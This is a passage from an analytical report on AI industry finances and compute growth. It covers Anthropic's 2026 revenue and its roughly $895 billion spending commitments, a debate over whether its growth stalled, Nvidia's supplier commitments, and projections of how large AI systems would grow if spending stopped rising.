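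Others think revenue will be that large. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing bought at short notice, and it expects long-term contracts to be cheaper.

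The schedule of payments makes the commitment less extreme than the headline figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $214 billion is in agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions. The first year's payments are $69.8 billion, slightly more than its current annualized revenue. Payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic also had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for two years of payments at the first year's rate. But some contracts require payment even for unused capacity, so a fall in demand would be expensive.

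Revenue has to rise by about 17% a quarter to keep pace with hardware costs that grow 1.9-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by 144% in the second. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argues that revenue nevertheless stalled during the third quarter. It averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter and $5.6 billion in the third. If it climbed steeply through the spring, it may have been near $5 billion by June, leaving little growth from July to September. Blodget estimated monthly revenue from quarterly totals, so fourth-quarter revenue will be a better test. If he is right, it would be not far above $17 billion, whereas 17% growth would bring it to about $20 billion.

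Customers' doubts have not stopped growth so far. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that 40% of companies in a survey of nearly 1,000 had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5 billion in the next quarter. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing, and the evidence since then mostly supports this. Funding looks sufficient for the sites due by 2028. The case for a slowdown is much stronger for 2029 and 2030, when investors would have to fund several more doublings before knowing whether customers will pay for the added computing.

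Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. These commitments help suppliers expand, but they also make more of the industry's money depend on continued growth in demand.

### What would happen if spending stopped rising

If every new record system cost the same as the last, speed could grow only as fast as speed per dollar. It would double every 2.5 years at the 32% annual growth implied by Pilz and colleagues' data, or every 1.7 years at the 49% that Epoch AI fitted to recent chip sales. If power were fixed instead, speed would double every 2.4 years, assuming speed per watt kept improving at its past rate.

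A site with Colossus 2's budget would then have the capacity of about 4 to 6 million H100s by June 2030, compared with 20 million in Pilz and colleagues' projection. Rising budgets have accounted for about 70% of the growth in leading systems, measured in doublings, so they matter more to the forecast than any plausible change in chip design.

Lower prices could soften the slowdown. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75%, so its products cost about a quarter of their selling price to make. If weaker demand forced the margin down to 50%, the same budget would buy twice as many chips, a one-time gain of one doubling. For now, Nvidia is revising its prices because its costs are rising.

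Growth in total world capacity would slow more gradually than growth in the largest systems. If total capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2026, manufacturers added about 32 million H100-equivalents that year. As chips got cheaper, the same annual spending would buy about 43 million in 2027 and 56 million in 2028. If no chips were retired, total capacity would still grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, slowing to about 1.4-fold by 2030.
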